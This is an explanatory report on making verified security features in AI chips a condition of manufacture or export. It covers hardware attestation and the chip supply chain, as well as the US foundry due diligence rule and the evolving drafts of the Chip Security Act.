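# Requiring verified safety features in AI chips as a condition of manufacture

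## How AI chips are made and where a government condition could attach

A manufacturing condition on AI chips is a rule that allows a factory to make or ship an advanced AI chip only after someone has verified that the chip has a stated property. An AI chip is a processor for training or running AI models in data centres, such as Nvidia's H100. The property might be a secret key that identifies the chip, a counter that records how much work it has done, or a circuit that stops it when an authorisation expires. Such features are usually called hardware-enabled mechanisms. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, defines them as secure components in AI chips or related hardware that help with policies such as usage restrictions and compliance checks. No known law makes manufacture conditional on such a feature.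 A US rule requires chip factories to verify certain properties of their products before export, and the US Chip Security Act also ties its requirements to export.

### Why regulators look at hardware

Compute governance is the use of control over computing power to influence who develops AI and how. The case for it rests on three features of computing power, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sets out. Large training runs are detectable because they need buildings and a great deal of electricity. Access is excludable, meaning that a government can keep advanced chips from a buyer, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. Computing power is also quantifiable in floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computation. This allows the EU's AI Act to place extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. In practice, regulators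 rely on the figures that developers report. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical means of checking them.

High-end data-centre AI chips are also a tiny share of all chips, so a rule about them could leave makers of phones and cars unaffected. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that they made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. The rule may have to widen over time, however. As CNAS points out, better chips and algorithms keep reducing the hardware needed for a given capability, so a control aimed at that capability has to cover more and more hardware.

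Six properties recur in the proposals:

- Identity: the chip holds a key of its own, by which an outsider can tell it from every other chip.
- Location proof: servers at known places time the chip's signed replies, which limits how far away it can be.
- Metering: a counter that the user cannot reset records how much computation the chip has done.
- Licence check: the chip slows or stops unless it regularly receives a signed authorisation.
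- Limits on links: the chip exchanges data at high speed with only a set number of others, which caps the size of a training cluster.
- Tamper evidence: physical interference leaves traces that an inspector can find quickly and cheaply.

These six properties contribute to safety only indirectly, by letting an outsider check a claim about AI development or giving a government the means to enforce a rule about it. A chip with all six would still run a dangerous model as fast as a harmless one. A developer who reports a training run below some threshold could support the report with meter readings, and an exporter could show that its chips are still in the country of sale. How useful a property is therefore depends on the rule it supports, and also on the engineering. Ansari sorted twenty mechanisms by readiness and found that the ones a treaty would need most, including on-chip metering, are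 the least mature.

### Signatures, roots of trust and remote attestation

Most of these properties depend on public-key signatures. A signer holds two matching keys, one private and one public. Only the private key can produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. In RSA, one of the oldest schemes, the public key is a pair of numbers (n, e) and the private key is a number d. The signature on a message m is the remainder of m^d after division by n. The signature is valid if raising it to the power e and dividing by n leaves a remainder of m.

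Take a toy key with n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, and suppose a regulator wants to know whether a particular chip still runs approved firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. The regulator's server sends the chip a fresh random number. A protected circuit on the chip computes a fingerprint of the firmware, combines it with the random number and reduces the two to a single value, say 2. It signs that value: 2⁷ is 128, which leaves 29 after division by 33. The chip returns 29. The regulator, who has the fingerprint of the approved firmware, works out independently that the value should be 2, finds the chip's public key in a registry and computes 29³ = 24,389, which leaves 2. The reply is good. With altered firmware the chip would have signed a different value. A recording of yesterday's reply would fail because the random number has changed, and a reply from another chip would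 fail under this chip's public key. (Anyone can break the toy key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real RSA keys use an n of more than 600 digits.)

In this exchange, called remote attestation, the chip uses its own key to sign a statement about its state. A company attestation, by contrast, is a firm's assurance to a regulator, backed only by the firm's word and its legal liability.

Remote attestation is useful only if the circuit that took the fingerprint and the key that signed it are sound. This bottom layer, called the root of trust, usually consists of a key and a little start-up code in memory that nobody can rewrite after manufacture. The start-up code checks the signature on the next piece of software before running it, that piece checks the one after, and so on. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes building on this arrangement with a security module for every high-performance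 data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware is valid and up to date and, where a rule requires a licence, that licence is current.

O'Gara and colleagues also require that the private key exist only inside the protected circuit and that a registry hold the public key beside an ownership record. Ideally the chip generates both keys itself, since a copy of a key made elsewhere may survive. Even then, a signing circuit gives a false measurement the same valid signature as a true one, and anyone who extracts the private key can forge any reply. Secure environments on today's chips were not designed to withstand an owner with unsupervised physical access, which an AI chip rule would have to address.

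### From design file to data centre

Nvidia hires other firms for every phase of manufacture, according to its *Proxy Statement for the 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026), so each chip passes through many companies. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes a similar route for a single accelerator.

Nvidia's engineers first describe the chip's circuit in code. They then use specialist design software and circuit blocks from third parties to turn the code into a layout file, commonly in a format called GDS, which specifies every shape on every layer. No physical chip exists at this stage, so a regulator could inspect only the design. It could ask to read the code for the security circuit and could keep a cryptographic fingerprint of the finished layout.

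The next step is making the masks, the patterned plates used to print each layer onto silicon. The foundry, a company that fabricates chips to other firms' designs, often makes them itself. *Mask Services* describes the mask-making operation at Taiwan's TSMC, the largest foundry, as the world's largest. TSMC routinely converts customers' layout data, known as GDS data, for its advanced masks. The conversion deliberately distorts the shapes so that they print correctly. A regulator could demand proof that a set of masks was made from the layout on file, but the shapes on the masks no longer match those in the layout, and comparing them would require the foundry's own conversion models.

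During fabrication, the foundry builds up the layers on wafers, discs of silicon that each carry many dies (the bare chips). The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. The foundry alone controls this stage, and it records how many wafers it started with each set of masks. An inspector could demand those counts and take sample dies for a laboratory to compare with the layout.

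TSMC's CoWoS process then places the processor die beside several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in one package. The stacks come from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. Outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs) also package and test chips. A regulator could check the foundry's figures at this step. Each model of AI chip uses a fixed number of memory stacks, so the memory makers' deliveries give an independent, rough count of finished chips.

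Test machines run electrical patterns through each package, reject the failures and sort the rest by performance. An inspector could first send the packaged chip a challenge like the one above at this stage and check the security circuit's response. A correct response shows that the feature works but reveals little about any undeclared circuits.

At about this stage the chip also gets its firmware and a key pair that serves as its identity. The chip either generates or receives the key pair and stores it permanently, for instance by burning microscopic fuses. The designer normally controls both steps through the keys that sign the firmware, even when a contractor's machines do the loading. A regulator could require every public key for a registry, or send someone to witness the process. Certifying firmware at the factory gives less assurance than certifying fuses or read-only memory, which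 don't change, because the designer can later replace the firmware with a signed update.

Contract manufacturers assemble and test the final products. Nvidia uses Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet. Their records can link serial numbers to boards, servers and buyers. But assembly can be reversed. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of production lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centres. They mention component pairing as one countermeasure, in which parts compare identifiers and stop working if someone recombines them.

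The last stage is export. Exporters need a licence for many destinations, and the government can attach conditions to it. In February 2026 the US government licensed small shipments of Nvidia's H200 chip to specific customers in China, on condition that the chips first be inspected in the United States. Nvidia reported in a filing that bringing the chips into the country for inspection exposes them to a 25% tariff, and that it had not yet earned any revenue under the licence.

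A manufacturing condition on keys or licence checks would fit best after the keys are installed and before the chips go to server assemblers. The feature is incomplete until the keys are installed, and the chips spread across more firms and countries once they go to the assemblers.

### How few firms the chain runs through

Economists measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to each layer of the AI industry. The use of frontier models scored about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) scored 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100 (one firm does about 90% of the work) and leading-edge lithography 10,000. A government would therefore have only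 a handful of companies to supervise if its rule applied to chip production, compared with many to find and supervise if it applied to AI developers or cloud companies.

Recent market figures also show this concentration. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) gives TSMC 75% of the foundry market, Samsung 6% and China's SMIC 5%. Those shares cover chips of every kind, and TSMC's share of advanced processors is even higher. In HBM, Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix at 50%, Samsung at 33% and Micron at 18% for the second quarter of 2026. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes from this structure that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from fabrication to its installation in a monitored facility and that, in the worst case, governments could halt production. The analysis leaves out legal, commercial and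 sovereignty obstacles, which are considerable because the firms are in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States. CNAS is more optimistic, arguing that only a few allied countries would have to agree because they hold the whole supply chain for the most advanced chips.

China is the main exception, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) concedes, though it still judges production monitoring quite feasible. It is uncertain how long that judgement will hold. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) used ASML's history to predict that China would have commercial-scale EUV machines in the late 2030s and the older immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) type in the mid-2030s. About six weeks later, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep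 ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported that deliveries to major Chinese chipmakers were planned for the same year. If those machines perform well in volume, the DUV forecast was too slow by most of a decade. China still appears to be far behind on EUV, despite a claimed breakthrough in October reported in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026).

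The timing matters because the features also take years. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread enough. *The Closing Window* (2026) therefore urges governments to keep the supply chain concentrated through export controls on chipmaking equipment, and lists a mandate on chip manufacturers as one way to get monitoring mechanisms built.

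### Making, selling, exporting, using

A government could attach a condition to any of four acts. Each version needs a stated property, someone to verify that the chip has it, and a consequence if the chip doesn't. The entries below are examples.

| Condition on | Stated property | Who verifies | Consequence if missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making | Every chip answers a challenge with a registered key | Inspector or approved laboratory at the factory | The factory holds or scraps the chip |
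| Selling | The chip supports location checks | Seller, with spot checks by a regulator | The sale is unlawful |
| Exporting | The chip has passed an inspection | Exporter and licensing authority | No licence, so no shipment |
| Using | Metered computation stays under a limit | Auditor, or the chip's own licence check | A fine, or the chip stops |

Each of the four conditions misses different chips. A condition on sale does not cover chips that a company designs for its own data centres, as Amazon, Microsoft and Meta now do. A condition on export misses chips that stay in the country where they were made, and its effect depends on which country imposes it, since a processor shipped from Taiwan to Texas is a Taiwanese export and a US import. A condition on use can cover chips that already exist, but the verifier has to find them first. A condition on manufacture covers chips that companies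 design for their own use and chips that never cross a border, provided the factory is within the law's reach, but it does not cover chips already sold.

Export conditions can also work as an incentive. CNAS proposed that the US Commerce Department define a set of security features and exempt chips that have them from new restrictions. A designer could still leave the features out and accept the restrictions, whereas under a manufacturing condition it could not have the chip made.

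The table simplifies the choice of verifier. The foundry could check the chips at the lowest cost because it already has the masks, wafers and production records, but it would have a conflict of interest because the chip designer is its customer. A government inspector would not have that conflict, but would need access to the trade secrets of both companies.

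## The US rule that makes chip factories verify what they produce

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, issued what lawyers call the foundry due diligence rule, which comes close to a condition of manufacture. A foundry that wants to ship a logic chip made on an advanced process must treat it as a controlled AI chip unless a company the government trusts vouches for the chip's performance or size. The rule came about three months after the public learned that TSMC had unknowingly been making AI processor dies for Huawei.

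### The dies that reached Huawei

US controls cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. In October 2024, the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a die made by TSMC. The design matched one TSMC was producing for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that government officials put the number of dies at more than two million. Lennart Heim, then at RAND, estimated nearly three million. Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 910C, combines two such dies, so the lower figure is enough for a million processors. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

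Since October 2023, BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, whatever the customer said about its performance. BIS (2025) explained in the new rule why this guidance had not worked. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors can still exceed the legal performance limits, and the guidance did not help foundries identify those chips. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have a packaging company build it into a much more powerful product. Even a foundry that did its own packaging might not know what it had made, because its contract could forbid it to analyse the customer's design file, and performance is hard to judge from such a file.

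BIS therefore chose two facts that a factory can establish without trusting its customer. The first is the process node, or generation of manufacturing technology, which the foundry already knows. The second is the number of transistors in the finished package, which the foundry and the packaging company can work out together.

### Every advanced logic chip starts out as an AI chip

The rule applies to logic chips made on a "16/14 nanometer node" or finer, and to any logic chip whose transistors are not flat. This includes current phone and laptop processors as well as AI chips. When a foundry or a packaging company (OSAT) wants to export such a chip, re-export it or transfer it within a foreign country, the law presumes that the chip belongs to category 3A090.a and that its designer meant it for data centres.

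Category 3A090.a is the top tier of the US control list for AI chips. It covers a chip if its total processing performance is at least 4,800, or if its total processing performance is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Total processing performance is roughly the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance is about 15,800 (990 × 16). Performance density is total processing performance divided by the area of the die in square millimetres.

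The presumption puts the burden of proof on the factory. Under the older guidance, a foundry could accept a customer's word unless something looked wrong. That word alone is no longer enough, and a foundry that cannot rebut the presumption must follow every licence requirement that applies to AI chips. The burden falls on foundries and OSATs, not on later sellers, and it does not extend to finished computers, which have their own categories.

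The rule gives factories three practical ways to overcome this presumption, which is so wide that it would otherwise stop most of the trade in modern chips.

**The designer's datasheet.** If BIS has approved or authorised the designer, the factory may rely on the designer's datasheet, or a similar statement, giving the chip's performance figures and showing that they are below the limits.

A foundry that packages the die itself may attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors, as long as it does the packaging outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China. For packages without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the limit is higher in some later years.

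If an approved packaging company (OSAT) packages the chip, its attestation of the count works the same way and has the same limits.

All three are company attestations. The chip produces no signature, and no government laboratory measures it. Only the counting routes require anyone in the factory to establish a fact about the product, and those routes are meant for customers whom BIS has not cleared. According to BIS, designers in the places eligible for authorisation account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue. For most of the industry's output, the evidence is therefore still the designer's own statement, but BIS now decides which designers' statements are sufficient.

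### A chip with 33 billion transistors

BIS defines the count so that a factory can calculate it without opening the design file. The "approximated transistor count" of a die is its area multiplied by the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre. The factory adds up the results for all the advanced logic dies in the package, leaving out the memory stacks and any dies made on older processes. A designer cannot lower the total by leaving part of the silicon empty, or by splitting one large processor into several small dies in the same package.

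Suppose a German start-up that has never applied to BIS orders a chip from TSMC. The process can hold 100 million transistors per square millimetre and the die measures 330 square millimetres, so the count is 33 billion. TSMC packages the chip in Taiwan and plans to send it in March 2027 to a firm in Malaysia that will mount it on circuit boards.

If the package has no HBM, the chip passes on TSMC's attestation, because the 2027 limit for such packages is 35 billion transistors. If it contains HBM, the limit stays at 30 billion and the chip fails. TSMC must then treat it as an AI chip, and since November 2026 sending one to Malaysia has generally required a licence. The start-up could still apply for approval and rely on its own performance figures, which might show that the chip is far below the threshold.

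The limits in the Federal Register text of January 2025 are as follows.

| Year in which the export is completed | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | under 30 billion | under 30 billion |
| 2027 | under 30 billion | under 35 billion |
| 2028 | under 30 billion | no separate figure |
| 2029 onwards | under 30 billion | under 40 billion |

The text allows 35 billion for exports "completed in 2027" and 40 billion for those completed "in 2029 or thereafter", but gives no figure for 2028, which looks like a drafting slip. On a literal reading, the German chip without HBM would fail in 2026, pass in 2027, fail in 2028 and pass again in 2029.

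The higher limits make sense because ordinary processors gain transistors with each generation, so a fixed limit would cover more of them over time. It also makes sense to treat HBM separately, since most AI chips need it and most other processors do not have it. Still, transistor count is only a proxy for performance. BIS judged it "very unlikely" that a chip under the limit would be an advanced AI chip, but that judgment is about typical designs, so the rule needs regular revision as designs change.

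### Approved companies, quarterly reports and a moving deadline

The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Broadcom, Cerebras, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Tesla. The OSAT list had 24, including ASE, Amkor and Powertech. TSMC, Samsung and Intel were also on the OSAT list, so they can vouch for dies they package for other foundries.

BIS drew up the OSAT list from companies that already handled advanced logic chips and were not headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country. It vetted them with other export control agencies, using public and government information. Companies applying to join either list must describe their ownership, chips and record-keeping, and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. An interagency committee decides on applications and can later suspend or revoke a company's status. The reviews are the closest the rule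 comes to inspection, but their purpose is to check that the company obeys export law.

Authorised designers face lighter requirements. At first, any designer headquartered in Taiwan or a partner country in BIS's groups A:1 and A:5 qualified if neither it nor its ultimate parent was located in Macau or an embargoed country, and if it agreed to give the foundry certain information. The foundry passes that information to BIS every quarter: who the designer is, which presumed or actual AI chips it bought, and how many.

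Each report comes with a questionnaire of 21 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the customer lacks a website, is ordering too much for a company of its size, or is paying more than the market price, and whether the final destination is a freight forwarder. Any "yes" that the foundry can't explain is a warning sign that it must investigate before going ahead. The questions all concern the customer and the transaction, not the chip's circuits.

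BIS expected the rule to create little extra work. It estimated that the changes would lead to 375 extra licence applications a year, plus 1,704 submissions connected with two licence exceptions. It expected those submissions to take 385 hours in total, or about 14 minutes each. BIS said it made foundries do the reporting because only a few can make such chips, and those few are in a position to help check a much larger number of designers and packagers.

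Automatic authorisation was due to end on 13 April 2026. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved this to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to apply and the agency more time to process applications. After that date, a designer without full approval counts as authorised only if it has applied for it, and only for 180 days after applying. A company that applied on 1 December 2026 would lose the status on 30 May 2027 unless BIS had approved it by then. BIS expected the extension to add 20 approved designers.

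The easy way into the system will soon end, and its replacement depends on how quickly a committee in Washington works. That dependence would be a much bigger problem for a rule about safety features, because someone would have to examine every new chip design as well as the company behind it.

### How US law reaches a factory in Taiwan

TSMC's main factories are in Taiwan, and most of its AI chips don't pass through the United States before they are packaged. The United States claims authority over these chips through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to certain goods made abroad with US technology.

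The US bases this claim on the machines and software in advanced foundries, some of which are themselves products of US technology. If such a machine is a major component of the plant, a chip made there counts as a "direct product" of that technology. If the chip also has the performance described in the control list, US law treats it as subject to the Export Administration Regulations, and its owner may need a US licence to send it to another country or transfer it to another company in the same country. BIS maintains that nobody can make advanced chips without US technology, software and tools. If that is right, the rule covers every advanced foundry in the world, at least in law.

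Because of the presumption, a foundry can no longer argue, as it could before 2025, that it had no reason to think a particular chip met the performance test. When TSMC passes a wafer to a packaging company across town, this counts as a transfer within a foreign country, so TSMC must be able to rebut the presumption before the wafer leaves or comply with whatever licence requirement applies. The 2025 rule also confirmed that BIS can notify a company directly that its foreign-made goods fall under US law. Senior officials may do this orally if written notice follows within two working days.

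Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the worldwide scope of this claim has survived, even though BIS has formally withdrawn most of the broader AI Diffusion Rule that introduced it. The claim does not let the United States put an inspector inside a Taiwanese factory without consent, since Taiwan's government has direct authority over the plant. The United States can, however, punish a foundry that gives false attestations and threaten its supply of equipment.

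Taiwan has used that authority mainly to control who receives its exports. In June 2025 its trade administration put Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC on its list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese companies need a government permit to supply them. A list of names would not have stopped the order that came through Sophgo, because the order did not name Huawei. A Taiwanese rule requiring foundries to check the chips they make would have a firmer legal footing than the American one, because it would not depend on where the foundries' machines came from.

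### Front companies and the changes of November 2026

The counting routes depended on how many transistors a package had, regardless of who had designed it. This made them useful, but it was also a weakness, because a Chinese company could in principle set up a subsidiary in a third country, commission a chip just under the limit, and have a Taiwanese or Korean foundry make it lawfully.

This became a political issue in mid-2026. At the end of May, BIS (2026) issued guidance confirming that exporters need a licence to supply AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever that company is located. The requirement dated from 2023, but it had become uncertain after the AI Diffusion Rule absorbed it into a worldwide licence requirement and BIS then announced that it would not enforce that rule. The guidance dealt with sales of existing chips, and Chris McGuire,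 a former State Department official, pointed out that it did not address a front company ordering custom chips directly from a foundry.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, wrote to the head of BIS in June that controls a company can avoid by ordering from a foundry "offer no meaningful protection to American national security", according to the Taipei Times.

BIS responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November. It deals mainly with Chinese companies that rent computing power in foreign data centres, but it also gives foundries and OSATs fewer ways to rebut the presumption for designers in places where AI chips need a licence. The details are in a Korean trade newspaper report by 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. Foundries and OSATs can no longer use the foundry's or the packager's count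 for a designer that is located, or has its ultimate parent, in China, Russia or another country in the restricted groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. BIS added Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil to this list because of the risk of diversion. For designers from all these countries, foundries and OSATs can use only the designer's datasheet, and only if BIS has already cleared the designer.

If the start-up in the example were in Singapore instead of Germany, the number of transistors in its chip would not matter. Even a chip with 10 billion transistors would count as an AI chip until BIS approved the designer.

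The change makes business harder for some legitimate companies. According to 이, small designers without approved status were the main users of the counting routes, and six of the 24 approved OSATs are Korean. The Korean OSATs may lose work from South-East Asian customers that have nothing to do with China. The change might still be justified, since a transistor count can't reveal a front company. But the new version depends on knowing who ultimately owns the designer, which is what a front company is set up to hide. A front company in Germany could still use the counting routes if its Chinese owner were well concealed. To detect it, the foundry would have to rely on its own enquiries into the customer, much as it did in the Sophgo case.

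Outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly the government enforces these requirements. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reported that a House member had demanded that officials enforce a Biden-era rule on how chipmakers check their customers, which is probably this one. The quarterly reports go to BIS by email and are not public. No published figures show how many orders foundries have turned away.

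### What would carry over to a safety feature

The presumption would be the easiest part of the rule to reuse. A government could presume that every advanced logic chip lacks, for example, a working location check, and apply the resulting restrictions until the factory showed otherwise. The regulator would not have to find suspicious chips, because a chip without evidence would not leave the factory. Such a duty can also start quickly. The rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January. BIS could move that fast because foundries already knew their process nodes and die areas and only had to report them.

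Some facts about safety features can also be counted. A factory could confirm that each package contains a particular security die, that it loaded one key into each chip, or that the number of keys in a registry equals the number of packages shipped. An outside auditor could check those figures against production records, just as with transistor counts.

Verifying that the feature works is a different kind of task from verifying a transistor count. Two honest people who calculate the count from a chip's area and transistor density will get the same answer. To certify a usage meter, someone would have to consider everything an attacker might try and establish that no sequence of commands resets the meter, that no test mode left over from production bypasses it, and that nobody outside the protected circuit holds a copy of its key. A foundry has the layout but usually no explanation of what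 the circuits are for, and BIS found that its contract may prevent it from studying the design file at all. BIS moved to node and transistor count because foundries couldn't reliably judge even a chip's speed, so it would be odd to expect them to judge its security. Someone else would have to evaluate the design. The foundry could then attest that it had manufactured the evaluated version, but an inspector could only test that claim by examining finished dies in a laboratory.

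A safety rule that accepted an approved designer's datasheet would also rely on the word of the companies it most needs to check. BIS trusts companies such as Nvidia and Alphabet because it considers them unlikely to help China get restricted chips, which is reasonable for that purpose. But a safety feature that meters or limits AI development would apply to those same companies, several of which train frontier models on chips they design themselves.

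For some exports, the government already requires more than a statement. A licensing policy for certain AI chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) requires applicants to supply data showing that the chips operate below set performance limits, and the H200 licences that followed required an inspection in the United States. This is closer to the evidence a safety condition would need, but it again concerns performance, which a laboratory can measure by running the chip.

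The rule is an export condition, so it does not regulate fabrication itself. It also applies to transfers within a foreign country, which means it covers nearly every delivery from a factory in Taiwan or South Korea. The chips it does not cover are mainly those that stay in the United States. If TSMC makes an AI chip in Arizona, a US company packages it and the buyer installs it in Texas, the rule does not require anyone to attest to anything.

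## Bills that make security features a condition of export

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, covers what happens to an AI chip after it leaves the factory, whereas the foundry due diligence rule applies a test of how powerful the chip is before it leaves. The bill would allow a chip to be exported only if the government has some way to tell whether smugglers have diverted it. The first version, from May 2025, required the chip itself to be equipped for this. Under later drafts, an auditor's visit or a signed statement from the owner can be enough, so a chip could comply without a design change.

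### Where the bill stands

The negotiated House-Senate text of the annual defence bill, the U.S. House's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), came out on 8 December 2026. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), it builds on the bill that the committee reported in June and the House passed in July. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) confirmed that the text includes the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. As of 9 December, Congress had not passed the negotiated bill.

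The year before, Nvidia had lobbied, with White House backing, to keep a similar measure out of the defence bill. The Business Times attributes the change of mood largely to a Senate hearing in early December 2026, where lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips being diverted to China.

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on 8 May 2025. A week later Representative Bill Huizenga, also a Republican, introduced the House version (U.S. House, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) with sponsors from both parties. Redrafts followed in July and August. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a further version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, and on 28 June Huizenga offered a weaker one as an amendment to the defence bill. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described the move to put all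 three bills into the defence package as an escalation of the technology rivalry with China. Negotiators can combine or rewrite earlier drafts, so the March and June texts indicate what the eventual law may say, but its wording could differ.

### From a built-in feature to a choice of methods

Cotton's version, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that AI chips be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Exporters could choose the mechanism, which the bill already defined broadly to include software, firmware, hardware and physical security.

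That first duty covered only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act became law, and 180 days is far too short to redesign a processor, so it could not have forced anyone to design new circuits. Those belonged to a second stage. Within a year, Commerce and the Defense Department were to study stronger features, including ways to prevent tampering, verify what kind of computation a chip is running, and change how a chip works after someone has acquired it illegally. The study also had to estimate what it would cost an attacker to defeat these features at scale. If Commerce judged any of them appropriate, it had to make them compulsory within two years. This second stage came closest to a manufacturing condition, because designers generally have to build tamper prevention into a product before it leaves the factory.

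A marked-up redraft of 15 July 2025, the U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), doubled the first deadline to a year and replaced "outfitted with" by "secured by". It also added a list of examples to the definition of a chip security mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be;
- periodic certifications by a company with its headquarters in the United States, or by its subsidiary, that all the chips are accounted for, if the company also certifies that it keeps continuous and secure control of them;
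- location checks by ping, in which a trusted server contacts the chip through secure software or firmware;
- other mechanisms that Commerce finds can verify location "with significant confidence".

Only the ping necessarily involves the chip itself. The redraft also dropped workload verification and the modification of stolen chips from the study. The next version, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), carried these changes into a proposed amendment to the previous year's defence bill. This rough draft still had a bracketed question about which records exporters would have to help maintain, and it required Commerce to report the results of its study a year before the deadline for finishing it.

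By March 2026 Commerce's duty had changed again, from ensuring that a mechanism could verify where a chip was to ensuring that it could verify whether the chip had been illegally diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable". The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) listed on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as mechanisms that might be accepted.

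Under the June text, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the Commerce Department first reports to Congress on which mechanisms are feasible, affordable and good for American technology leadership. It then has to require mechanisms only as far as the report recommends. The department may set different requirements for different regions and companies.

| | May 2025 | July and August 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
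|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Export-controlled AI chips, computers containing them and close equivalents | The same, narrowed to products marketed for AI data centres | Export-controlled advanced AI chips | Export-controlled AI chips and computers designed or marketed for data centres, excluding CPUs and network switches |
| Deadline for the first duty | 180 days | One year | One year | One year, with a report to Congress after 210 days |
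| What the mechanism verifies | Location | Location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip | The same, within the limits of Commerce's recommendations |
| What counts as a mechanism | Software, firmware, hardware or physical security | The same, with audits, company certifications and pings as examples | Audits, company attestations, pings and others | The same, including attestations by any body Commerce considers reliable |
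| Reporting duty | Licence holders report credible information about a wrong location, diversion or tampering | The same | A report whenever the mechanism fails to rule out diversion | Commerce may include the March duty |
| Study of stronger features | Within one year, including tamper prevention and workload verification | Within two years, including tamper prevention | Within two years | Within two years, including tamper prevention |
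| Are stronger features then compulsory? | Yes, if Commerce finds them appropriate | Yes, if Commerce identifies any | Commerce decides | Commerce decides |

Suppose an American cloud company wants to ship 10,000 AI chips to its own data centre in Malaysia. Under the May 2025 text, each chip would need a working means of verifying its location before export. Under the June 2026 text, Commerce could instead accept a periodic statement from the company that all the chips are accounted for, as long as the company certifies that it controls their operation, repair and disposal. This statement is a company attestation, like those foundries give about transistor counts, so the chips could be identical to those on sale today.

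That may be a reasonable compromise for catching smugglers. A large American company has a lot to lose from a false statement, and an auditor who counts chips in a locked hall may learn more than they would from pinging a chip of uncertain security. The approach is much less useful as a model for a manufacturing condition, because nobody has verified any property of the chip.

Audits also have weaknesses. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by Rehman (2026), points out that the March text calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be random or at short notice. An owner who knows when the auditor is coming can bring chips back for the count or remove ones that should not be there. Commerce could require surprise visits in its regulations, but the act would not oblige it to.

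The act's reporting requirement became stricter between 2025 and March 2026. Under the 2025 texts, a licence holder had to report only if it obtained credible information that something was wrong, so a company that never looked would have had nothing to report. The March text requires a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. A chip that stops responding would therefore be reportable. This is close to the presumption in the foundry rule, where missing evidence counts against the product. The June text weakens the requirement by saying that Commerce's final rule "may include" it.

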